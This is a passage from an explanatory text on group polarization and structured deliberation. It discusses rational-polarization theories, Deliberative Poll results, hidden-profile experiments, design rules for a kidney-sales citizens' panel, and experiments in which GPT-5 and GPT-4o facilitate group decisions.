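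They see little reason to believe that either set of influences is much stronger than the other. If so, good deliberation should polarize about half of all groups and moderate the rest, and one group's shift is very weak evidence of a bad discussion. Suppose groups ruled by social pressure polarize 80% of the time, and an observer starts out thinking social pressure and good deliberation equally likely. Seeing one group polarize should raise the observer's confidence in social pressure only from 50% to 62%. If ten groups discussed ten unrelated issues and all of them polarized, the odds in favor of social pressure would rise to about 110 to 1. Ten groups that all discussed kidney sales would not be nearly as informative, because the same ignorance could have kept all of them too near the middle before they talked.

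Together, the two scenarios can explain any result after the fact. If a group moderates, we can say its views were too extreme, and if it polarizes, we can say its members were ignorant. We need independent evidence to choose between these explanations. For example, if ignorance was holding people near the middle, those who learn the most should usually move the furthest. Among the like-minded supporters of immigration in Turku, only those who learned little became more extreme, so learning is unlikely to explain their shift.

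### Can careful people reason their way to an extreme?

Some philosophers defend the reasoning behind polarization. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, discusses an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Both sides became more confident. Each had looked more closely at the studies that contradicted its view, and had often found real weaknesses in them.

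Kelly argues that a real flaw is a good reason to discount a study, whatever prompted someone to look for it. The same applies to alternative explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a believer in deterrence may look for no other explanation, while a sceptic may notice that the state is also richer, which is a good reason to give the figures less weight. Scientists also put more effort into explaining results that don't fit their theories than results that do.

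In a like-minded group, however, everyone looks for flaws in the same side's arguments. Suppose the cases for and against kidney sales each contain five flaws, and a panel that leans against sales finds four in the case for and one in the case against. The flaws it found are all real, but it will still think the case against sales is better than it is. Kelly accepts that people who know about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it has strengthened, because their sample of the evidence is biased. The defence therefore applies only to people who are unaware of the tendency, and a city could remove the defence by explaining group polarization to its panel on the first morning.

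Hearing from the other side would help, but members may have little reason to make the effort. Kelly (2022) argues in *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias* that it can often be practically rational for individuals to pass up chances to share evidence with other groups, even when sharing would benefit society.

Limited memory could have a similar effect. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, simulated groups of 50 people in a world with 500 reasons for or against a claim. Each person could remember seven. In some groups, when people's memory was full, they worked out which side all their reasons supported and then forgot the weakest reason on the other side. Only 45 of 1,000 such groups agreed. The others split into two camps, each increasingly confident, whereas groups with unlimited memory always converge in this model. The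 same kind of forgetting could also strengthen a lean that everyone shares, though a whole group moving one way is different from a split into camps.

Singer and colleagues consider this strategy rational because simply forgetting the weakest reason can be worse. Suppose someone can remember only four reasons. She has two against kidney sales, of strengths 6 and 7, and two in favour, of strengths 6 and 8, so she favours sales by 1. She then hears a new reason against them, of strength 5, and her evidence now opposes sales by 4. If she forgets the weakest reason, which is the new one, she goes back to favouring sales, although she has just seen that her full evidence opposes them.

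If she instead forgets the weaker reason in favour, she keeps the right conclusion but opposes sales by 10 (6 + 7 + 5 − 8), when her full evidence supported opposing them by only 4. This exaggeration is a serious problem for the claim that the strategy is rational. She could avoid much of it by remembering that she had dropped a reason in favour, even if she forgot what it was.

### Should a group be able to predict its own shift?

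A panel that has read about group polarization might predict, before anyone speaks, that it will become more opposed to sales. That seems odd, because members who expect to hear good reasons to change their minds could change them now.

Standard Bayesian theory, which treats beliefs as probabilities that people update on evidence, makes this objection precise. A rational person's current confidence in a claim must equal the confidence they expect, on average, to have later. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* and Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) both show that two ideally rational people can still move further apart after learning the same facts. But neither person can expect in advance to move in a particular direction.

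Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that people can rationally expect such a shift when their evidence is hard to interpret. In the main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make a word. She knows that it can if a fair coin landed heads and can't if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she can be certain. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed it, though the letters may give her a faint sense that one is there. Dorst models her confidence in heads like this:

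- There is no word (probability 1/2), and her confidence falls to 1/3.
- There is a word and she finds it (probability 1/4), and her confidence rises to 1.
- There is a word and she misses it (probability 1/4), and her confidence rises to 2/3.

Haley's confidence moves toward the truth in every case, so she should expect the search to make her more accurate. Yet she knew before she started that her average confidence afterwards would be 7/12, or about 0.58. In an experiment, people with puzzles like Haley's ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%. The average was 36.3% for people whose puzzles had a solution only if the coin landed tails. The difference was much smaller when participants saw marbles drawn from an urn, which are easier to interpret.

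Dorst suggests that arguments work similarly, because people find it easier to recognize good arguments than bad ones. Hearing arguments for one side would then move people toward that side on average. In one of Dorst's numerical examples, a single argument raises average confidence in its conclusion from 0.50 to 0.53.

A LessWrong post, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, replies that Haley should estimate in advance how likely she would be to have each experience if there is a word and if there isn't. Failing to find a word, or sensing that one is there, would then be ordinary evidence, and the predictable shift would disappear. If she still expected a shift, her reasoning would be falling short somewhere.

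A commenter on the post tries to turn the shift into a sure profit, but the trade fails. If Haley expects her confidence in heads to average 0.52 after the search, the commenter would pay her $0.50 for a $1 bet on heads and $0.48 for the right to receive a $1 bet on tails after the search. The commenter would then have paid $0.98 for a guaranteed $1. But before the search Haley thinks tails has a 50% chance, so she has no reason to sell a bet on it for $0.48. Her position is still strange, because she expects to undervalue tails later while reasoning well.

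The main question is whether Haley can be rationally required to respond differently to two situations that she can't reliably tell apart. In Dorst's model, she should be 2/3 confident that there is a word when she has missed one, and 1/3 confident when there is none. Critics can accept that she sometimes senses a word but still argue that she should treat that feeling as evidence whose reliability she knows.

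This dispute matters less for the kidney panel than it might seem. Dorst also proves that a long series of such steps can predictably leave Haley almost certain of something she first thought only 50% likely, even though she expects each step to make her more accurate on the question she cares about. So even if Dorst is right, reasonable members can end up with a mistaken view. Dorst claims only that real-world polarization might be rational.

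### Enclaves that later generations judged right

In 1776, the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which governed the Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey, told local meetings to expel members who refused to free the people they enslaved. In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. Both groups were like-minded and held a position that many contemporaries considered extreme. The Philadelphia meeting even used social pressure, which those who call polarization an error consider a cause of mistakes. Yet hardly anyone now thinks either group should have been more moderate.

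In 1792 the House of Commons took a middle course and voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the trade remained legal until 1807.

But supporters of slavery became more extreme too. Many of its defenders in the American South had called it a necessary evil, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". The two sides had moved toward opposite extremes, so the shift alone can't show which of them was wrong.

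How each side treated contrary evidence is more informative. Thomas Clarkson, a member of the London committee, interviewed sailors who had worked on slave ships. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published an autobiography in 1789 that gave readers testimony they had rarely heard. Several southern states, by contrast, made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing.

Abolitionism shows that a like-minded minority can be right, but not how often this happens. People remember the enclaves that proved right and forget many of the others. The case also shows a limit of full-consideration attitudes, which depend on a person's own values. A slaveholder with cruel enough values might have supported slavery even after unlimited reflection. Calling that view wrong requires a moral judgment, which can't be made just by measuring how opinions change.

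### What would show that the panel's shift was an error?

Besides a comparison group that doesn't discuss the question, the city would need evidence of why members changed their minds and what they would conclude with fuller information.

To judge whether a panel's move toward an extreme was an error, researchers could start by asking members privately which reasons persuaded them and where those reasons came from. If thirty people cite the same article and take their agreement as confirmation, the panel has counted the same evidence more than once. If most members can't name a reason but know what their neighbours think, social pressure becomes a more likely explanation, although people also forget good reasons that once persuaded them.

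The city could then give the panel the best arguments it had missed. If the panel's average rose from 0.25 to 0.38, most of the original shift would have depended on not having heard those arguments. If the average stayed at 0.25, the shift might have been sound, or the members might have become attached to their conclusion.

To help separate these possibilities, the city could run more panels, giving the same arguments to half of them before discussion and to the other half afterwards. Kelly argues that the order in which people receive evidence shouldn't affect what it is reasonable for them to believe, as long as they end up with the same total evidence. That total includes the objections and alternative explanations they have thought of, so people who hear the same arguments in a different order can reasonably disagree if they think of different ones. With unlimited reflection, though,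 they would think of every objection and explanation. So if the two sets of panels reliably settled at 0.25 and 0.38, at least one set would be away from its full-consideration average, but the city still wouldn't know which.

### Why are moderation and agreement not proof of accuracy?

The AI-assisted panel moved from 0.40 to 0.55, which is moderation by the measure P. An adviser can produce moderation, which may look balanced, without improving anyone's judgment. For example, an adviser that always offers two arguments for each side and presents them as equally good, whatever their merits, would tend to pull people toward 0.5 on every question. The adviser has helped if the members' full-consideration average is 0.60. But if that average is 0.20, the assisted panel has gone from 0.20 away from it to 0.35 away, while the unassisted panel, at 0.25, has polarized to within 0.05 of it.

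Agreement doesn't reliably show that a group is right, either. When rational people each choose once, a cascade can lead them to the wrong answer, and letting them choose repeatedly may not correct it for a long time. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who repeatedly see each other's choices but not the information behind them. They can all choose wrongly for many rounds even while their private information supports the right choice. However large the group, it learns only as fast as a small group whose members see each other's information directly.

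Groups can also agree because they have lost information. In simulations by Singer and colleagues, people with unlimited memory took an average of 61,291 steps to arrive at the same set of reasons. People who could remember only seven reasons, and forgot at random, took 3,633. An AI that reduces two days of discussion to seven points could speed up agreement in a similar way. If its summary leaves out the debt collector's warning about lenders, the panel may agree sooner because it has fewer points to dispute.

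## Which rules of deliberation reduce these errors?

If an unassisted panel makes fewer mistakes, there are fewer possible explanations for a gap between its conclusion and an AI-assisted panel's. Organizers can't prevent every mistake, but they can decide who sits together, what members read, when they reveal their opinions and whether the group has to agree. A Deliberative Poll has rules for all of these.

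### How does a Deliberative Poll work?

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organizers called the event America in One Room. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

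1. A polling organization recruits a random sample of the public and surveys its opinions before anyone sees any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the subject checks a briefing that gives the best arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The organizers divide the participants at random into small groups, which in Dallas had about 13 members and stayed together all weekend. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without revealing a view.
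4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with each other. In Dallas, small-group and expert sessions alternated and lasted 90 minutes each. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers.
5. Everyone answers the first questionnaire again, in confidence. The groups never vote, raise their hands or try to reach an agreement.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining a discussion. In 2019 it had 844 members.

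Several of these steps address the causes of group polarization. The briefing and the experts add arguments that a lopsided group might not raise. Members also have less reason to compete for the position their group admires, because nobody has to announce a final opinion. The discussion seems to matter as well as the reading, since Fishkin and colleagues report that people who received only the information from a Deliberative Poll changed their opinions little or not at all.

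### What happened in 21 polls?

Luskin and colleagues pooled 21 Deliberative Polls, most of them from the United States and Britain, in which 5,736 people discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gives 2,601 group-issue pairs. Besides polarization (P) and homogenization (H), they measured domination, the movement of a group's average toward the position its more advantaged members started with:

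D = (mean after − mean before) × direction

where the direction is +1 if the advantaged members start above the group's average and −1 if they start below it. Luskin and colleagues treated men, better-educated people and people with higher incomes as advantaged. Suppose the richer members of the unassisted kidney panel started at 0.50, above the panel's average of 0.40. The panel then fell to 0.25, away from them, so D is −0.15. If they had started at 0.30, D would be +0.15, even if nobody had listened to them. D therefore measures where a group went, and other evidence has to show who influenced it.

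| | Share of group-issue pairs | Average on a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Homogenization | 59.5% | +0.013 |
| Domination (range across types of advantage) | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to +0.008 |

Groups moderated slightly more often than they polarized. The average shift of −0.022 is tiny, equivalent to one person in a group of ten moving 0.22 toward the other side while the other nine did not move.

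People moved by an average of 0.203, a fifth of the scale, and the average opinion on an issue moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other. P is still close to zero because movements in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two groups start at 0.40, and one falls to 0.30 while the other rises to 0.54. The first has polarized by 0.10 and the second has moderated by 0.14, so their average is −0.02. Movements can also cancel out within a group, for example if four people move up by 0.20 and another four move down by the same amount.

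The results are close to the even split that Luskin and colleagues expect from good deliberation. However, social pressure could also produce a P near zero if each group followed its most forceful member and those members pulled in different directions. The members of each group would still become much more alike, so the low figure for homogenization is better evidence against strong conformity than the low figure for polarization.

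Some of the homogenization may occur without discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online Deliberative Polls about technology policy, each with a control group that only answered the surveys. On most questions, opinions in the control groups also became more alike between the first survey and the second. In the larger poll's control group, variance typically fell by 6.8%. A fall of that size would lower a standard deviation of 0.25 by about 0.009, which is most of the 0.013 fall that Luskin and colleagues found. The polls differ in too many ways to subtract one figure from the other, but the comparison shows why a survey-only group is worth including.

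### Did people only drift toward the average?

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the order of participants, from most opposed to kidney sales to most supportive, changed. If people simply conform, for example by each moving halfway toward the group's average, that order stays the same. If they respond to arguments, some who began as sceptics should end up more supportive than some who began as supporters.

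They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of all possible pairs of people that keep their order minus the share that swap. It equals 1 if nobody changes places. In the larger poll, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, τ was typically 0.248 after deliberation and 0.296 in the control group. It was lower after deliberation on 69 of the 71 questions, and on 41 of 44 in the second poll.

The result is consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 65% of pairs kept their order, and a τ of 0.248 means about 62% did. Most of the reshuffling therefore occurred even without discussion, probably because people answered a little differently each time. Conformity could account for some of the rest. Goyal and colleagues compared people across the whole poll, so if the members of one room all drift toward 0.3 and those of another toward 0.6, many people will change rank relative to people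 in the other room without having heard a good argument.

In a third poll, run in 2021 with American colleges, researchers could match transcripts to opinions. Each group's opinions moved in the direction of the support its members voiced, and so did the opinions of people who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples, which suggests persuasion. New ideas made no clear difference. The researchers didn't vary what participants heard, though, so people may have spoken in favour of proposals they were already coming to support.

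### What did America in One Room add?

The polls that Luskin and colleagues pooled covered many issues on which people had no firm position. Fishkin and colleagues looked instead at the issues that most divide Americans. Of the 47 proposals in Dallas, they classed 26 as extremely polarized because many members of the two parties stood at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the weekend, Republicans and Democrats had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, while the control group's views hardly changed. On 19 of these proposals, the parties' change was statistically significant or brought both parties to the same side.

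"Polarization" here means the distance between two parties, which can shrink even as one of them becomes more extreme. Support for admitting fewer refugees, scored from 0 to 10, fell from 7.05 to 4.72 among Republicans and from 3.30 to 2.39 among Democrats. The parties ended 1.4 points closer, although Democrats had moved further toward the end they already favoured. Support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 6.82 to 3.51 among Democrats, who ended up opposing it, and from 2.68 to 1.35 among Republicans, who already did.

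People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved closer together on all 26 proposals. This was almost inevitable, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inward. People in the control group who started at the ends faced the same limit, so comparing the two groups corrects for it, and the difference between them was still significant on all 26 proposals.

Ratings of the other party on a scale of warmth also rose, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. Fishkin and colleagues report that some of the event's effects faded, but others, such as a difference in how people intended to vote, were still large more than a year later.

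The event is good evidence that a mixed group can discuss a bitterly partisan issue without its two sides moving apart. It doesn't show that the participants ended up closer to their full-consideration attitudes. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may also have been more open to persuasion than people who only agreed to fill in a survey.

### What does the wider research show?

Deliberative Polls are a small part of the research on group discussion. *Deliberation and Polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) reviewed 80 studies from several disciplines, covering discussions that ranged from classroom sessions of less than an hour to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Of the 67 studies that found an effect, 43.3% reported more polarization and 46.3% reported less.

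The results varied with the kind of group:

| Kind of study | Number | More polarization | Less polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 63.6% | 27.3% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26.2% | 54.8% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 23.9% | 52.2% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| In political science journals | 39 | 35.2% | 58.9% |
| In social psychology journals | 19 | 57.9% | 15.8% |

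Political scientists tend to use mixed groups, facilitators, briefings and long discussions together, while psychologists often study short discussions with none of these features. The table therefore can't show whether facilitators prevent polarization or other features made the difference. Researchers in each field may also find it easier to publish the result their colleagues expect. Caluwaerts and colleagues counted studies without weighting them by size, so a classroom exercise counts as much as a national poll.

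The review also raises another possible explanation for the effect of facilitators. A facilitator who works for the researchers may unintentionally reveal that the researchers hope people will moderate their views. The review could not determine whether facilitators improve discussions or only convey this hope. Many of the 67 studies proposed a cause for their results, but very few tested one cause against another.

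### Mixing and briefing

The most direct remedy for group polarization is to seat people with different views together. The Turku experiment tested this separately from the other rules, and opponents of immigration moderated their views much more in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. The Finnish language experiments showed that rules and a moderator can also help when everyone leans the same way.

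Random seating produces mixed tables only on average, so it can still leave some tables where nearly everyone agrees. A city that already knows its panel members' first answers can prevent this by spreading supporters and opponents evenly. If 60% of a panel leans against kidney sales, for example, every table of eight can have about five opponents and three supporters.

A briefing can help even a perfectly mixed group, which may have no one who knows the best argument for one side. The evidence for briefings is less direct than the evidence for mixing, because the polls always combined a balanced briefing with experts, moderators and random groups. Their results therefore don't show how much polarization the briefing prevented.

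### Disagreement and known experts

Mixed opinions may also help groups solve hidden profiles. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups, the information each member first read made the best candidate look worse than the rest. Each student privately chose a favourite, and the researchers then formed groups according to those choices.

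| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Different wrong candidates | 46 | 26% |
| One for the best candidate, two for wrong ones | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had read all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when no member initially favored the best candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the information rather than 54%, which gave the best candidate's good points more chances to come up. A single dissenter was enough, as groups in which all three members disagreed did no better.

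The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and Stasser and Titus found no benefit from a similar attempt in 1985. It is also hard to attribute the 62% entirely to disagreement, because someone who picks the best pilot from misleading information may be unusually perceptive, or may simply keep the right answer under discussion. Even with such a member, 38% of groups chose a different pilot.

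The dissenters in this experiment believed what they said. Earlier studies had found that groups also make better decisions when someone plays devil's advocate, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that this could be due to the structure of the exercise rather than the dissent.

Another remedy is to tell the whole group which member is an expert on which subject. Stasser and colleagues (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, considered expert roles as a way to get members to share what only they know. Researchers writing in Social Science Space (2013) gave one member of each group extra information about a fictional company and varied how many of the others knew who this expert was. When a majority knew, groups had a much more thorough discussion of the facts that only one person held. It may therefore not help for the moderator of the kidney panel to know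 that one member works as a debt collector if most of the panel doesn't know.

Assigning expert roles may help less when members have competing goals. Toma and Butera found in 2009 that competition led people to withhold facts that only they knew, but not facts that everyone knew. A panel member who hopes to win the argument may keep quiet about a fact that weakens her case, even after the moderator introduces her as the expert on it.

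These remedies mostly help members share facts, which is sometimes not enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* found that people rarely identified the best answer even after reading the record of a discussion in which members had shared everything. A panel may need time to review a written list of all the considerations, with the source of each one marked, so that members can notice when they are counting a point twice or dismissing it because it is inconvenient.

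### Private judgments, ballots and rounds

Members can prevent a cascade by writing down their judgments before they hear anyone else's. In the earlier example, a majority of 25 independent hunches was far more reliable than a panel that answered in turn. The benefit comes from using the written answers, so a cascade can still start if the organizers file them away and the members then announce their conclusions one by one.

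Keeping first opinions private during the discussion may also help people listen. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt gave some people invented information about what the other members preferred. Those people were less likely to solve a hidden profile than people who were told nothing, because they paid less attention to the facts discussed. According to the British Psychological Society, groups that began by sharing their preferences also did much worse, and Mojzisch said that 90% of group discussions begin this way.

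A moderator can seat people who disagree at the same table and ask for their reasons before their conclusions. This is compatible with the finding that disagreement helps. People can only respond to a disagreement they know about, but it will come out through the reasons they give, and by then everyone will have heard some of those reasons.

A secret ballot at the end of deliberation addresses reputational cascades by letting members reject a view they were afraid to challenge. But the group still doesn't hear the objections they never raised, and the ballot may come too late if everyone's silence has already made them doubt themselves.

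If everyone's hunch is equally reliable, changing the speaking order doesn't make a cascade any less likely to be wrong. It helps more to use several orders at once. Suppose the fifty members sit at five tables of ten, each with its own first speaker, and each table has a 25% chance of a wrong cascade. If the tables don't influence each other, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 10%. Rotating the first speaker between questions also stops one confident person from leading the panel on all of them.

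The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, combines several of these ideas. People give anonymous written judgments, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own judgments over several rounds. The reasons matter because a round that reported only the panel's average could make members agree more without making that average more accurate, as in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment.

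Few of these rules have been tested on their own. Researchers have separately varied the mix of opinions, members' knowledge of who the expert is, and whether people learn each other's preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also compared groups with and without disagreement, though they could not form the groups entirely at random. The polls tested briefings, expert panels, moderators and confidential questionnaires together, and the Finnish researchers tested discussion rules together with a moderator. The argument here for rotating speakers is based on a model.

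### What do the rules cost?

Anyone who helps a group deliberate can also steer it. Whoever writes the briefing chooses which arguments to include, the organizers choose which experts to invite, and a moderator can move on quickly from a point or ask a sympathetic follow-up question. More than 90% of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This suggests that obvious pressure was rare, but people may not notice a moderator who always calls on the same side first.

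A biased briefing can do more harm than a biased discussion at one table, because all participants read the same briefing. With many tables, a forceful supporter at one may offset a forceful opponent at another. But if the briefing describes organ trafficking in vivid detail and gives deaths on the transplant waiting list a single line, it may push every table the same way, and adding tables won't help.

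Requiring members to agree also has drawbacks. Luskin and colleagues expect it to make members more alike and to make it harder for them to weigh the merits. In a research summary, the National Communication Association suggests that people may be more open to new information when one member decides and the others advise, because new facts no longer threaten the agreement. For a panel on kidney sales, that arrangement would give one person's values too much weight. Individual questionnaires avoid both problems, but then the panel never has to settle on a law all its members can accept, as a legislature or jury might.

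Strict rules can also exclude useful contributions. The online platform that Goyal and colleagues studied uses an automated moderator and limits speakers to 45 seconds at a time. This stops anyone from dominating, but 45 seconds is too short for a panel member to explain six years on dialysis.

People rarely deliberate in highly structured panels. Most political talk happens among friends and relatives who largely agree, know little about the subject and have no briefing. Panel members reach their conclusions under unusually good conditions, so an ordinary conversation better shows what people are likely to conclude without help. An AI adviser might greatly improve on the ordinary conversation but add nothing to the structured panel. A city that runs only one kind of unassisted group therefore can't tell whether it needs an AI or could get the same improvement by structuring its meetings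 better.

### A strong unassisted group

The following specification combines the remedies for the kidney question. None of the studies above tested the whole combination, so the city would need to check that it works.

1. **Assignment.** Recruit one random sample and divide it at random into unassisted panels, AI-assisted panels and a group that only answers the surveys. Compare the opinions of those who attend with those who drop out.
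2. **Number of panels.** Run many separate panels. If the final averages of similar panels have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, 18 panels of each kind give the difference between them a standard error of 0.05.
3. **First judgments.** Ask members privately for a position and their reasons. Let some panels of each kind skip this step, to see whether stating a position makes people cling to it.
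4. **Briefing.** Have a supporter and an opponent of kidney sales write it together and approve each other's sections. Commission a second version from another pair and give each version to half of the panels.
5. **Members' knowledge.** Before the discussion, collect experiences and objections from every member. Give the panel the full list without names, and tell everyone who has relevant experience if that person agrees.
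6. **Seating.** Spread supporters and opponents evenly across tables of about eight, using the first survey where there is one. Let people who might be afraid to speak meet separately first if they wish.
7. **Discussion.** Begin with considerations and leave conclusions until later. Rotate the first speaker, allow time for long accounts and hold no public votes. Assign moderators to panels at random and don't tell them what result the researchers expect.
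8. **Second round.** Halfway through, collect anonymous positions with reasons, return the reasons to the members and let them reconsider alone before they talk again.
9. **Final judgment.** Use a secret questionnaire and don't ask for consensus. If the city needs a single decision, apply the same voting rule to every panel's answers afterwards.
10. **No AI.** Use human moderators and human authors for the briefing, and ask members not to consult chatbots, including overnight. A simple timer is acceptable if the AI-assisted panels use it too.
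11. **An ordinary comparison.** Let some additional groups discuss the question for the same length of time with no briefing, moderator or rules, so that the city can measure what the structure itself changes.

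## What happens when comparable groups deliberate with and without AI?

Nobody knows the right answer about kidney sales, so a difference between the two kidney panels can't show whether the adviser corrected its panel or misled it. This is easier to judge on a task with a known answer. If groups with an AI find the answer more often than similar groups without one, and the AI doesn't know the answer itself, the AI has probably reduced the errors the groups would have made alone. This reduction is called "repair" here.

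### Can an AI help a group find an answer it doesn't know?

Córdova and colleagues tested this with 138 groups of three people. Each group chose between three candidates for a faculty job, each rated average, good or exceptional on ten criteria. The researchers told everyone that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, while B and C had three each. But each member saw the ratings on only six criteria, which made A look best to one member, B to another and C to the third.

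A third of the groups deliberated without AI. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarize what members had said about each candidate, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed close to agreement. Whenever someone posted a message, the system scored the likely usefulness of each intervention from 0 to 100 and intervened only if the highest score was above 70. In 46 groups everyone saw the same messages from the AI, and in another 46 each member received private ones.

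Of the groups without AI help, 32.6% voted unanimously for A, compared with 56.5% of the groups with either kind of AI help. The difference has a rough 95% interval of 7 to 41 percentage points.

GPT-5 knew which criteria existed and, when it wrote to the whole group, which member had information about each. It didn't know any ratings, so it couldn't deliberately steer a group toward A. When a group was already settling on A, GPT-5's devil's advocate messages would have argued for B or C. The experiment is therefore good evidence of repair. But an observer who didn't know that A was the best candidate would see only that groups with an AI chose A much more often, and could easily mistake the repair for steering.

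GPT-5 did somewhat more than help with the process. As devil's advocate, it named a rival candidate and gave strong reasons to prefer that person. Its summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was how members were supposed to find the answer.

### Did the AI improve what groups knew or how they used it?

The obvious explanation for the gain is that members shared more of what only they knew. Unassisted groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six facts about A that only one member knew. Groups with private AI messages mentioned 1.9, a difference that could easily be chance, and groups with shared messages mentioned 2.3.

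Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group could tell that A was best, given their own information and everything the group had mentioned. The table gives the number of groups that voted unanimously for A.

| Members who could tell that A was best | No AI | Private AI messages | Shared AI messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
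| Two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |
| All groups | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

Nearly all of the gain seems to have come from how groups used their information rather than from the extra information itself. If groups with shared messages had known the same things but succeeded only as often as equally well-informed unassisted groups, they would have chosen A 36% of the time, barely more than the 32.6% for groups with no AI. The same calculation for private messages gives 32%. These are rough estimates and could be well off, because some of the numbers in the table are tiny.

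The assisted groups sent almost 60% more messages endorsing a choice of candidate than the unassisted groups did, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. Because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, anything that helped members agree could raise the success rate.

Suppose 60% of the unassisted groups voted unanimously for someone. The reported odds then imply that about 86% of the assisted groups did, and that the share of unanimous votes that went to A rose only from 54% to 66%. In that case, more agreement alone would account for over half of the gain. Agreement was a reasonable goal in this task because members earned a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote. On a moral question, an AI that mainly helped people agree might do no good.

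### Why did another facilitator not improve decisions?

Alsobay and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, and some saw one message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both kinds of facilitator had the same main instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any information about the cities.

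| | Chose the best city | Mentioned enough facts to favour the best city | Every member added a new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 31% | 60% | 39% |
| One message | 21% | 48% | 44% |
| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 23% | 63% | 61% |

The AI facilitator led groups to mention 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than unassisted groups did, while human facilitators made no clear difference. The AI also addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

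But decisions didn't improve, and chance could explain all the differences in how often groups chose the best city. A rough 95% interval for the AI's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better. That excludes a gain as large as the hiring experiment's 24 points, so the two results probably differ for some reason other than chance.

The experiments differed in at least six ways that could matter.

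| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Three | Five |
| What members' own information favoured | A different candidate for each, including the best one | The same wrong city for everyone |
| How to identify the best option | Count the exceptional ratings | Weigh up facts such as "higher than average humidity" |
| Model and timing | GPT-5, when it seemed useful | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds and when addressed |
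| Challenge to an early agreement | Yes | Not part of the instructions |
| What counted as success | All three members voted for the best candidate | Most members reported that the group had chosen the best city |

Members' starting views probably matter. In the airline pilot experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups did far better when one member favoured the best candidate from the start than when everyone favoured the same wrong one. Every hiring group had a member whose information pointed to A, and a facilitator that keeps the discussion open gives that person more time to persuade the others. No city group had such a member. However, unassisted groups succeeded about equally often in the two experiments, so it would be too simple to say that the city task was harder.

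The clear rule for choosing a candidate may have helped too. Once a summary showed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had, the members could count them. With a list of a city's pros and cons, members still have to decide how much each item matters, and they can give more weight to facts about the city they already prefer.

GPT-5 also challenged groups that seemed close to agreement. Among people whose AI wrote to the whole group, 76% saw at least one such challenge, compared with 56% of those who received private messages. GPT-4o mostly drew out and organized information. The additional facts covered the three cities more evenly, including one that was never a serious contender. The share of groups with enough information to choose the best city was only slightly higher than without help. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words in a ten-minute discussion, and some participants felt rushed.

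The definition of success might also explain part of the difference. All five members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 city groups, so a facilitator had little disagreement to resolve. If GPT-5 helped the hiring groups largely by getting the last member to agree, a similar effect could hardly have appeared in the city experiment.

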